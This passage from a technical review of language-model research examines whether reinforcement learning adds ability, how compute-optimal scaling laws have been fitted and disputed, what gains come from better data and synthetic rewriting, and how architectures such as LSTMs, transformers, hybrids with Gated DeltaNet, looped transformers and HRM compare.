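Training just 13 numbers therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement from retraining every weight. So few numbers seem unlikely to hold much new mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training may have changed only its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions.

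The jump from 76% to 91% probably overstates the effect. In the experiments on harder problems, the same unmodified model started at 88.2% on GSM8K and rose to 91.8% with 13 trainable parameters, so much of the 15-point gain may reflect how the first test was set up. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar questions. They tested only mathematics.

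### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

These results bear on a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) defends the second view. It reports that the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) can already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained model uses. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. Six popular algorithms performed about equally well, and all fell far short of what the base model's samples showed to be possible.

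Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success on a single attempt has risen from 16% to 45%. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has an 87% chance of solving B at least once, while the trained model can solve only A.

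If reinforcement learning only makes existing ability more reliable, then sampling the base model more cleverly should give similar gains without training. Majority voting is a simple way to do this, and it had mixed results in Gan and Isola's experiments. For the smallest Qwen model in the table above, voting added 10.3 points on GSM8K, compared with 13.3 for GRPO. For the Olmo 3 base model on MATH-500, voting added only 4.9 points, compared with 20.7 for GRPO. The Olmo result doesn't refute the view, because a better way of choosing among the samples might find correct answers that the model gives too rarely to win a vote.

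The idea that a solution is "already in" the base model is also meaningless without a limit on the number of attempts. A language model gives every token some probability, so it could produce any solution by chance. If a solution has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9, it will write that exact solution about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts. Similarly, a program that plays random legal chess moves could play a brilliant game without having any skill at chess. Raising a success rate from one in a billion to one in two would deserve to be called a new ability.

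*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* takes the other side.

The paper, published in 2026, argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the capabilities of its base model if the training follows a curriculum, which usually means working from easier problems to harder ones. This could help because, under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its sampled answers earn the same reward. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, and GRPO samples eight answers. The chance that any of them is right is less than one in a thousand. If practice on easier problems first raises the model's success rate to one in 20, the chance of at least one right answer rises to about 34%.

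The same reasoning suggests that longer training could produce abilities that short runs don't, because each new skill can bring harder problems within reach. The comparisons above used short runs. Gan and Isola trained with GRPO for 200 steps, and Morris and colleagues went through their problems three times. Their results are good evidence that a little reinforcement learning mostly draws out what a model can already do, but poor evidence about what a much longer run could achieve.

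Distillation is clearer evidence about the architecture. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports that a model can learn new patterns of reasoning by imitating a stronger teacher, and that this extends the range of problems it can solve. The student's architecture could therefore hold better weights than reinforcement learning had found, but the student had lacked good examples to learn from.

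### Why these are not pure tests of the optimiser

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, whereas the searches near trained weights reward it for correct answers. These searches therefore change the objective and add information about the task, as well as using a different search method. Weights that do better on GSM8K may be worse at predicting text. If so, missing them was not a failure of the original optimiser, which was optimising text prediction.

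The amount of new information can be very small. Choosing 50 copies out of 5,000 takes about 400 bits to record, and 13 numbers of 16 bits each hold 208 bits, about as much as 26 letters of plain text. Most of what the improved models know must therefore come from pretraining. But a few bits can change a score a lot. Someone who speaks eight languages might fail an exam by answering in the wrong one, and three bits are enough to specify the right one. Their score would improve because they had been missing that instruction, so the improvement wouldn't show that they had studied badly.

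A pure test of optimisation would keep the data and objective fixed and look for weights with a lower loss, or with the same loss and more ability. The optimiser comparisons come closest to this, and the differences they found were modest. But all the optimisers compared start from random weights and follow gradients downhill, so they may all miss the same distant solutions. If a better solution lay in a narrow crater with no slope leading to it, AdamW, Muon and Gauss–Newton could all miss it and still finish with almost equal losses.

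## Pretraining experiments that change the data

New optimisers have improved language models only modestly, while better training text has helped more, at least in small models and on the usual tests. Researchers have also found ways for models to learn much more from the same text, which makes it harder to tell when a model is short of data.

### A formula for size and data

The standard way to compare the effects of network size and amount of text is a formula fitted to the final losses of many training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and proposed

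L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where L is the loss per token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text. The size term, A/Nᵅ, shrinks as the network grows, and the data term, B/Dᵝ, shrinks as the number of tokens grows.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. The table applies three versions of the constants to it.

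| Constants | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed | 1.690 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| 2022, before rounding | 1.693 | 0.062 | 0.221 | 1.98 |
| 2024 refit | 1.817 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.01 |

The refit comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI. They reconstructed 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots on a published chart. They found that the program that fitted the 2022 constants had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse still. The 2022 constants implied that the best use of training compute was about 70 tokens per weight, whereas the refit gives about 20, in line with the other two methods in the 2022 paper.

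On all three versions, GPT-3 would have gained more from extra text than from extra weights. With the refitted constants, unlimited weights would have lowered its loss by 0.06, and unlimited text would have lowered it by 0.13. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, which had four times as many weights and was trained on about a fifth as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Despite the dispute over the constants, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice to train smaller models on more text is robust.

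For many recent models, however, the size term is larger than the data term, because developers now use far more text per weight. For a network with Olmo 3's 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens, the refitted constants give a size term of 0.107 and a data term of 0.046. These estimates are rough, because the longest of the original runs used about 500 billion tokens and the constants were fitted to a different dataset.

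The D in the data term measures both the amount of distinct text and the amount of training, because the original runs went through nearly all their text only once. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the term to both, so a large data term may partly reflect too few optimisation steps.

### Why the size term is not the ideal designer's limit

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret the size term as the shortfall of a perfectly trained transformer with N weights. If that were right, the term would be the approximation error in the standard split, and no choice of weights could reduce it. But they had no perfectly trained transformers to measure, only networks that an optimiser had trained from a random start.

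Suppose the best weights for some network would give a loss 0.02 above E, but training levels off at 0.06 above E, however much text it gets. The fitted size term would be 0.06, and no one could tell from the measured losses that two-thirds of it came from training's failure to find those weights. If training fell short by the same amount at every size, the fit would include the shortfall in E, where it could be mistaken for unpredictability in the text. The two fits in the table put E at 1.69 and 1.82, which differ by about twice GPT-3's whole size term.

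Fits under different optimisers show how uncertain the individual terms are. Wen and colleagues fitted the formula separately for AdamW and Muon. For a model with 1.2 billion weights, the fitted size term is 0.83 with AdamW and 0.66 with Muon. But Muon's E and data term are higher, so the predicted losses after 24 billion tokens are almost the same, at 2.90 and 2.89. The lower size term therefore doesn't show that Muon removed a fifth of the architecture's limit.

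Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, found the same problem in more than 250 runs with five optimisers. When they refitted AdamW's constants repeatedly, leaving out one run each time, A was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. Very different constants explained the results about equally well, because a change in one made up for a change in another. They therefore kept AdamW's constants for every optimiser and gave each of the others two multipliers:

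L = E + A/(ρ₁N)ᵅ + B/(ρ₂D)ᵝ

An optimiser with a ρ₁ of 1.2 gets as much from a billion weights as AdamW gets from 1.2 billion, and ρ₂ is the equivalent ratio for tokens.

Volkova and colleagues report that a change of optimiser can be modelled as a change in the effective amount of data, and a change of architecture as a change in the effective number of weights. This is some evidence that the familiar optimisers have much the same size term. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) also found nearly identical exponents for the optimisers it compared, so the better ones kept a roughly constant advantage as compute grew. But agreement among these optimisers is weak evidence about weights that none of them can reach.

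### Seven recipes and seven corpora

The formula treats every token in a corpus alike, so it can't show how much improving the text would help. An experiment published in September 2026 measured this by combining old and new training text with old and new model recipes (the architecture, optimiser, initialisation and training settings together).

For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one published recipe and one public corpus. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. The first corpus was OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last was UltraFineWeb, which draws on much larger collections of web pages and filters them with more sophisticated methods.

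The researchers trained models with five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. With a fixed budget, a larger network can train on fewer tokens. The researchers therefore tried several network sizes at each budget and kept the model with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus. All the models used the same vocabulary and read up to 2,048 tokens at once. Losses on different corpora aren't comparable, so the researchers compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions.

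At 10¹⁹ operations, changing from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, or 1.51-fold per year. Changing the recipe gave a gain of 3.7, or 1.24-fold per year. The recipe figure is close to an independent estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that training efficiency has probably improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the adoption of a well-tuned transformer.

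The recipe figure can't be attributed to either the architecture or the optimiser alone, because the experiment changed both together. The changes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 included the position encoding, the activation function in the feed-forward layers, the placement of normalisation, the weight initialisation, the optimiser's settings and the learning-rate schedule.

### Whether the gains are independent

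The researchers concluded that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at a budget of about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations and fitted an additive model, in which each score is an overall average plus one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus. The additive model accounted for 88% of the variance. They trained each combination only once at this stage, so the remaining 12% could be random variation or real interaction between recipe and corpus.

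If the gains in compute efficiency were independent too, adopting both the new corpus and the new recipe would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 44 (12.0 × 3.7). But the researchers measured a joint gain of 1.57 times per year, which compounds to only about 15 times over six years. For someone who already had the 2025 corpus, the 2025 recipe would have reduced compute by a further factor of only about 1.25.

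Both results can be true, because a fixed gain in score does not correspond to a fixed multiple of compute. Suppose the 2019 system's score rises by eight points between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations, but by only four between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹. Suppose also that new data adds four points at every compute budget and a new recipe adds two.

| Improvement | Points added | Compute needed to match the old system at 10¹⁹ | Saving |
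|---|---|---|---|
| New data | 4 | 10¹⁸ | 10 times |
| New recipe | 2 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.2 times |
| Both | 6 | 5.6 × 10¹⁷ | 18 times |

The points add up exactly, but the joint saving is 18 times instead of 32, because the last two points come from the steep part of the curve, where each point takes less compute to gain. Something similar may have happened in the experiment, or the improvements may overlap, or they may save less compute at the smaller budgets where the new system matches the old one. Whichever explanation is right, the factors of 12.0 and 3.7 don't multiply to give the total progress, and the 12.0 doesn't show how much someone who had already adopted everything else would still gain from better data.

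### Why the result may not hold for large models

The largest compute budget in this experiment was only 10¹⁹ operations, enough to train about 290 million weights on 5.8 billion tokens, at 20 tokens per weight. GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute. The researchers suggest that small networks benefit especially from carefully chosen text because they have little spare capacity, whereas a large network can train on a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts.

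Filtering also leaves less text. A developer who keeps only the best pages may have to train on them dozens of times, and the researchers note that this has generally worked worse than using a larger corpus of lower average quality. The 2019 corpus would have the same problem in a longer training run. Its nine billion tokens are enough for a run of 5.8 billion, but a run as long as GPT-3's would go through them 33 times.

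The gain from new recipes may be larger than 3.7 times at scale. The researchers think newer recipes helped mainly by making large training runs possible, for instance by preventing the gradient from exploding. A small run that never becomes unstable gains nothing from this. The experiment also left out improvements that make finished models cheaper to run. The researchers tuned little besides the step size, so they expect the uncertainty in the recipe gains to be greater than their error bars show.

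The choice of benchmarks visibly affected the data results. Models trained on the Pile, a corpus with 22 kinds of source, including scientific papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, seemed to do much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. This is unsurprising, since the test, OLMES, consists largely of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have favoured the Pile. The experiment therefore measured how well each corpus prepared models for OLMES, which may be quite different from how well it would prepare them for intellectual work in general.

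Most of the corpora were selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers did not test synthetic text, new writing by experts or post-training. They point out that choosing more carefully from a fixed archive can improve the data only so far.

### What filters select

DataComp-LM is a data-selection contest with a standard pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, standard training recipes and 53 tests. Entrants choose which text to keep and how to mix it, for models with 412 million to seven billion parameters. DataComp-LM found that filtering text with a trained model was the key to a good training set.

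*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the organisers' filter as a small classifier that learns to tell good examples from random web pages. The good examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses for training assistants, and from questions and their most popular answers on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They don't include encyclopedia articles or books. The classifier scores every page in the pool by its resemblance to these examples, and the organisers keep the highest-scoring pages.

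The selected text therefore contains more questions, answers and explanations than random web pages do. Training on it probably makes a model more useful, because people mostly want language models to answer questions and explain things. The selected text is also more like the tests, so part of the benefit may come from practice with their format, which would not help with a task that looked different.

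People raised the same doubt about Microsoft's phi models. From 2023, Microsoft trained these small networks on filtered web text and on textbook-style lessons and exercises that larger models had written. The phi models matched much larger networks on some tests, but critics suspected the exercises were too similar to the test questions. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that a similar shift towards benchmark-like data explains much of the apparent progress in released models.

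Training a model on data chosen with a test in mind can produce real ability, as working through past exam papers does for students. To measure that ability, researchers need tests that the people who chose the data did not have in mind. Comparing the effects of different datasets is easier when the rest of the training recipe stays fixed. *DataDecide* (2025) provides models trained on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from four million to a billion weights, so researchers can apply a new test to all of them without worrying that the optimiser or architecture also changed.

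### Learning more from the same text

If text runs short while compute keeps growing, developers will want to use the extra compute to help models learn more from the same text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. To study the shortage at small scale, they limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but used as much compute as they found useful.

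The usual approach would be to train a larger network on the same text repeatedly. This helped up to a point, but then the networks began to overfit, meaning they learned peculiarities of the training text and got worse on new text. A network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss Kim and colleagues reached this way was 3.75.

A much stronger use of weight decay fixed the problem. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which discourages the network from fitting details that occur only once or twice. Kim and colleagues found that their largest networks needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, larger networks did better again, and the loss followed the curve

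L = 3.43 + 0.05/N¹·⁰²

with N in billions. The curve predicts that a network of unlimited size would reach 3.43 on the same 200 million tokens.

Next they trained several networks from different random starts and averaged their output scores. Together, three networks of 300 million weights each achieved a loss below 3.43, the predicted limit for one network of any size. This may be because a single network tends to learn only one of several useful patterns in the text, while networks with different starts learn different ones. The predicted loss for an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size is 3.17.

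Kim and colleagues also estimated how much text the ordinary approach would need to match each result.

| Method | Text the ordinary approach would need |
|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, 1.4 billion weights | 2.09 times as much |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size (predicted) | 2.29 times |
| Five networks of 1.4 billion weights | 3.75 times |
| Unlimited networks of unlimited size (predicted) | 5.17 times |

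The 5.17 figure depends on a series of fitted curves, in which the limits of earlier curves serve as data for later ones. The 3.75 figure is more reliable because it comes from trained networks. Kim and colleagues found similar gains when they repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but they had only four amounts of text from which to extrapolate. The comparison has not been tested with trillions of tokens.

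Some of the gains were possible without more weights in the finished model. Kim and colleagues used eight networks of 300 million weights to generate text, mixed it with the original text, and trained one new network of the same size on the mixture. The new network's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best network of that size trained on the original text alone. It kept 83% of the benefit of using the eight networks together.

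Even a single teacher helped. A new network trained on a mixture of the original text and text generated by one network of the same size and architecture did better than that teacher, reaching about 3.43. The teacher had learned only from the same 200 million tokens, so the student received no outside information. The architecture therefore allowed better weights than ordinary training had found, and the original text contained enough information to find them.

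The gain was larger in an experiment on mathematics. Kim and colleagues continued training Meta's Llama 3.2, a model with three billion weights, on four billion tokens of mathematical text. With the usual settings, its average score on three mathematics tests rose from 24.3% to 30.6%. Smaller batches and repeated passes over the data raised it to 35.8%, and averaging the outputs of eight such models gave 40.6%. Training on the full 73 billion tokens with an earlier project's settings gave 39.2%. Kim and colleagues call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the model trained on 73 billion tokens did not get the improved settings, and running eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one.

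### Rewriting the text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* by using another language model to rewrite the same amount of text. The eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 turned each of 164,000 web documents into up to 32 different Wikipedia-style articles. The researchers then trained a 300-million-weight network on the originals and the rewritten versions together, and measured its loss on new text from the original web source. This avoids the main objection to benchmark-like data, because the test was ordinary web text, which the rewritten versions resembled less than the originals did.

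The loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41. To match that, the baseline would have needed an estimated 1.48 times as much real text. Additional rewritings helped less and less, and the benefit had almost levelled off at 32. Placing all the versions of a document next to each other, with the original last, raised this multiple to 1.64. The best method divided each document into pieces and had Llama write reasoning between them to explain how the next piece might follow from the earlier ones. This raised the multiple to 1.80, and the average score on three easy tests rose by 9%, compared with 5% for simple rewriting.

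Llama had been trained on far more text and could add information from it, so these results don't show that 200 million tokens contain enough information for such gains. Kim and colleagues argue that this isn't the whole explanation and that a model trained on the same data might eventually do its own rewriting. They did not test this from scratch because their small networks couldn't follow the instruction to rewrite a document.

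The compute spent on the other model also matters when people call synthetic text efficient. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a network trained to imitate an earlier language model called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training compute, but that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT.

### Why a shortage of data can be a limit of the learning method

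The ordinary approach's loss of 3.75 was only partly due to the small amount of text, 200 million tokens. More text would have lowered the loss, but better use of the same text also lowered it, to a level that the ordinary approach would have needed several times as much text to reach. The data term in the fitted law therefore depends on both the text and the method used to learn from it.

Overfitting also depends on the training method. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) extended the formula to separate the number of distinct examples from the amount of repeated training on them. They replaced the data term with one term for too little training and another for overfitting. For a fixed amount of data, their formula implies a best network size, beyond which larger networks do worse even with unlimited compute. In one experiment, with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the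 best network had about 250,000 weights. But they note that the constants depend on the training recipe. Networks trained on 200 million tokens also had a best size with the ordinary amount of weight decay, but with much more weight decay that limit disappeared over the range tested.

A stronger optimiser would not necessarily have solved the problem, because weight decay works by preventing the network from fitting its training text as closely as it could. An optimiser that only reached a lower training loss might have made the overfitting worse. In the standard split of error, most of the improvement came from lower estimation error, because the changes in training produced weights that did better on new text.

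Missing data sometimes does limit a model. For example, no learning method can extract a drug's side effects from text that never mentions the drug. But nobody knows the lowest loss that any method could reach from 200 million tokens, so nobody can say how much of the remaining gap is due to missing information. People learn a language from far fewer words than a language model needs, which is one reason to suspect that present methods leave a lot of the information in their data unused.

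## Pretraining experiments that change the architecture

Researchers can also keep the training text fixed and change the network. In such experiments, the move from recurrent networks to transformers produced a very large gain, and most later architectural changes produced much smaller ones.

### From the LSTM to the transformer

In 2024 Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of published language models and estimated that better algorithms had reduced the training compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which algorithms were responsible. They changed one part at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million weights, trained each version on the same web text, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

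| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each part of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Newer position codes | 1.44 |
| Newer non-linear function in the feed-forward part | 1.17 |
| Simpler form of normalisation | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedule | Less than 1.05 |

No single change to the architecture saved half the compute, and the changes together saved less than their separate results predicted. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to recreate an early transformer, the separate results predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but they measured only 1.33-fold. The size of this shortfall is uncertain, because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many training runs, and comparing individual runs gives 2.7. For the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM, the separate results predicted 21.7-fold,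 while the fitted curves give 7.9-fold and individual runs give 5.9-fold.

All these figures are far below 22,000, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some gains grow with compute. They trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million weights, and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. After they subtracted the minimum loss of 1.9, the best results at each level of compute closely followed two curves:

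LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7/C⁰·⁰⁶⁷

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2/C⁰·⁰⁹³

where C is the number of arithmetic operations. The transformer's larger exponent means that its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's advantage is proportional to C⁰·²⁸, with C the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles each time that compute grows tenfold. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 4.4, it needs 29 times as much. At the compute levels of 2017, the curves imply a ratio of about 77.

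Changes to the transformer since 2017 hardly affected the exponent, which was 0.089 for the early version. Replacing AdamW with SGD also had little effect on the exponent.

### How much rests on extrapolation

The upper end of this range is extrapolated, and even the lower end, the 29-fold figure, seems to extend slightly beyond the measurements. Gundlach and colleagues used 40 training tokens per weight, so by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, their largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷ operations. Their fitted curve implies that an LSTM would need nearly 10¹⁸ to reach a loss of 4.4.

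The estimate for 2023 extends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly 100,000 times the compute of the largest runs. At that scale, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the transformer. Dividing compute better between network size and text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, contributes a further factor of 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, including an assumed doubling from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their weights for each token. These gains multiply to about 3,360, and the transformer accounts for 72% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

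Small errors in the exponents matter a great deal over such a distance. If the gap between them were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the predictions at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed. The statistical error in each exponent is tiny, but better training settings for the LSTM could change its exponent by more than that. For example, the LSTM's gradient passed back through only 32 tokens at a time, although the texts were 128 tokens long. This is a common way to save computing resources when training recurrent networks, but it weakens the training signal for connections between distant words.

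In independent work, Ho and colleagues attributed a factor of 60 to the same transition, and Sanderson and colleagues estimated a factor of 20 to 50 at around 10¹⁹ operations. The evidence that the transformer brought a gain of tens of times by 2017 is therefore fairly good, but the estimate of 352 depends mainly on extending two curves.

### Why data seemed to matter more after 2019

This is compatible with the comparison of seven recipes and seven corpora, which found a 12-fold gain from data and only a 3.7-fold gain from model recipes. Its oldest recipe was GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so the comparison excludes the largest architectural gain, an improvement of tens of times before 2019.

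Gundlach and colleagues used one corpus throughout, so differences in data could not contribute to their results. They measured loss, whereas the other experiment measured benchmark scores. The other experiment also used up to 10¹⁹ operations, about a hundred times as many as the largest LSTM run.

Gundlach and colleagues show that any estimate of progress depends strongly on the baseline. Suppose developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without inventing anything new. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Compared with an ordinary transformer, their advantage stays at a factor of two.

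Their total also falls short of the estimate of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data might account for some of that gap, since they did not include data in the total. They cite evidence that most older web corpora are within a factor of three of each other in efficiency.

### Mixing attention with recurrence

*Olmo Hybrid* describes a model with seven billion weights that closely follows an Olmo 3 model of the same size but replaces three-quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent design whose updates can track swaps. The Allen Institute kept the training as similar as it could.

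The hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens. It also matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with 49% fewer tokens. After pretraining, it was better than Olmo 3 at mathematics but worse at code. After midtraining, it led in all five main groups of tests, by 0.8 to 3.6 points. Its advantage was larger on long documents. When the institute used the same method to prepare both models for long texts, the hybrid scored 76.9 on a standard test at 64,000 tokens, compared with Olmo 3's 70.9.

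The two large models differed slightly in size and training settings, so the institute also ran smaller experiments with identical data and optimiser settings. It trained each architecture at seven sizes, from 60 million to a billion weights, and fitted the usual formula for loss, L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. With both exponents set to 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. A transformer would therefore need about 1.8 times as many tokens to make B/Dᵝ as small as the hybrid's. A and E didn't differ clearly between the two architectures.

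When the institute let the exponents vary, it found no statistically clear difference in them, and the hybrid's advantage became less certain. At 10²² operations, the formulas predict a loss 0.042 lower for the hybrid, with a 95% interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

Similar exponents mean that a worse architecture can catch up if it gets a roughly constant multiple of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite two earlier studies, Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022), that also found little change in exponents across architectures or optimisers. The gaps at equal size can be small too. For models with a billion weights tested on a set of answers, *Olmo Hybrid* reports average losses of 0.682 bits per byte for the transformer, 0.677 for a network with only Gated DeltaNet layers, and 0.669 for the hybrid. These networks process text in very different ways, yet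 their losses differ by no more than 2%. The LSTM is an exception if its lower exponent reflects the architecture rather than how people trained it.

### Why expressive power might save data

*Olmo Hybrid* uses a simplified theory of language learning to explain why the ability to track swaps should help a model predict ordinary text. In this theory, predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills, a few common and most rare. A network learns each skill once it has seen enough relevant tokens, so the loss falls in many tiny steps that together look like a smooth curve.

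The institute's researchers added the assumption that each architecture can express only some of these skills exactly. It can approximate the others, for instance by storing many separate cases, but this takes more examples. If the network eventually learns both kinds equally well, the inexpressible skills increase the data term by a factor of

(1 − ε) + ε(T′/T)ᵝ

where ε is the share of skills that the architecture can't express, T is the number of relevant tokens needed to learn an expressible skill, and T′ is the number needed for an inexpressible one. Suppose a transformer can't express 10% of the skills and needs 100 times as many examples for each of those. With β = 0.22, the data term grows by 18%, and the transformer needs about twice as many tokens to make up for it. The theory can therefore produce a saving of the size that the institute measured, although nobody has measured ε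 or T′ for real text.

The experiments support this theory only partly. Hybrids with Gated DeltaNet did better than hybrids with Mamba, which can't track swaps. But a weaker form of Gated DeltaNet, without the setting that lets it reverse part of its memory, had almost the same losses as the full version. The two differed much more in a test where the model had to follow changes to a set of pointers and then read a stored bit. The full hybrid was almost perfect, whereas the weaker one got only 57% right in the hardest case, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers acknowledge that the hybrid's lower loss may have another cause, such as more stable training.

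### Reusing the same layers

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how much looped transformers gain from repeating their layers. Every network in their main experiment ran 20 layers for each token. The first two and last two were always separate layers. The middle 16 were either all different, or a block of eight layers used twice, four used four times, or two used eight times. The networks therefore cost about the same to run but had different numbers of weights. Schwethelm and colleagues fitted 116 training runs with

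L = E + A/(N₁ + rᵠN₂)ᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N₁ counts the weights used once, N₂ counts the weights in the repeated block, and r is the number of repetitions. If φ were 1, repeating a block would be as good as adding new layers. If it were 0, repetition would bring no benefit.

The fitted value was 0.46, so running a block four times is equivalent to having 4⁰·⁴⁶, or about 1.9, separate blocks, but it takes as much compute as four. A looped network with 410 million weights performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion. At equal compute, networks that used the block four times had losses 0.05 to 0.08 higher than ordinary transformers. The gap was still 0.061 in a test with about 20 times the compute of the largest runs in the main experiment.

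Looped networks compare much better with ordinary networks by number of weights than by computation. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. But four passes through 1.4 billion weights take roughly as much computation as one pass through 5.6 billion.

Results also depend on the kind of test. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* also found that networks stored about two bits of knowledge per weight whether or not they looped, but that looping made them much better at combining facts. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), adding loops improved performance on simple reasoning tasks 1.19 times as much as adding new layers. Schwethelm and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier comparisons at equal compute, where looped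 models had higher loss and did worse on factual knowledge but matched or beat ordinary models at reasoning. Average loss may therefore understate the ability of an architecture that is better at reasoning than at recalling facts.

### Disputed credit for HRM and TRM

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient published *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, which describes a network of the same name (HRM) with only 27 million weights. Inspired by the brain, the network has a fast part and a slow part that take turns updating its internal state. HRM scored 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, more than some large language models of the time. Sapient presented this as a challenge to the dominant approach, in which a large model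 reasons in a chain of thought.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, then tested HRM on hidden puzzles. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The foundation also changed one part of the system at a time and measured the effect on the public puzzles.

| Change | Result on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
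| Ordinary transformer of the same size in place of HRM's two parts | Within about 5 points of HRM, without tuning |
| One round of refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Up to eight attempts instead of one | Score doubled |
| Training only on examples from the puzzles used in the evaluation | 31% instead of 41% |
| 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best result |

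In refinement, the system feeds the network's output back into the network for another attempt. Most of the benefit came from using refinement in training. A network trained with up to 16 attempts scored over 15 points higher on its first attempt than a network trained with only one. The altered copies are versions of the same puzzle with the grid rotated or flipped, or the colours exchanged. Including some of them was important, but far fewer were needed than Sapient had used.

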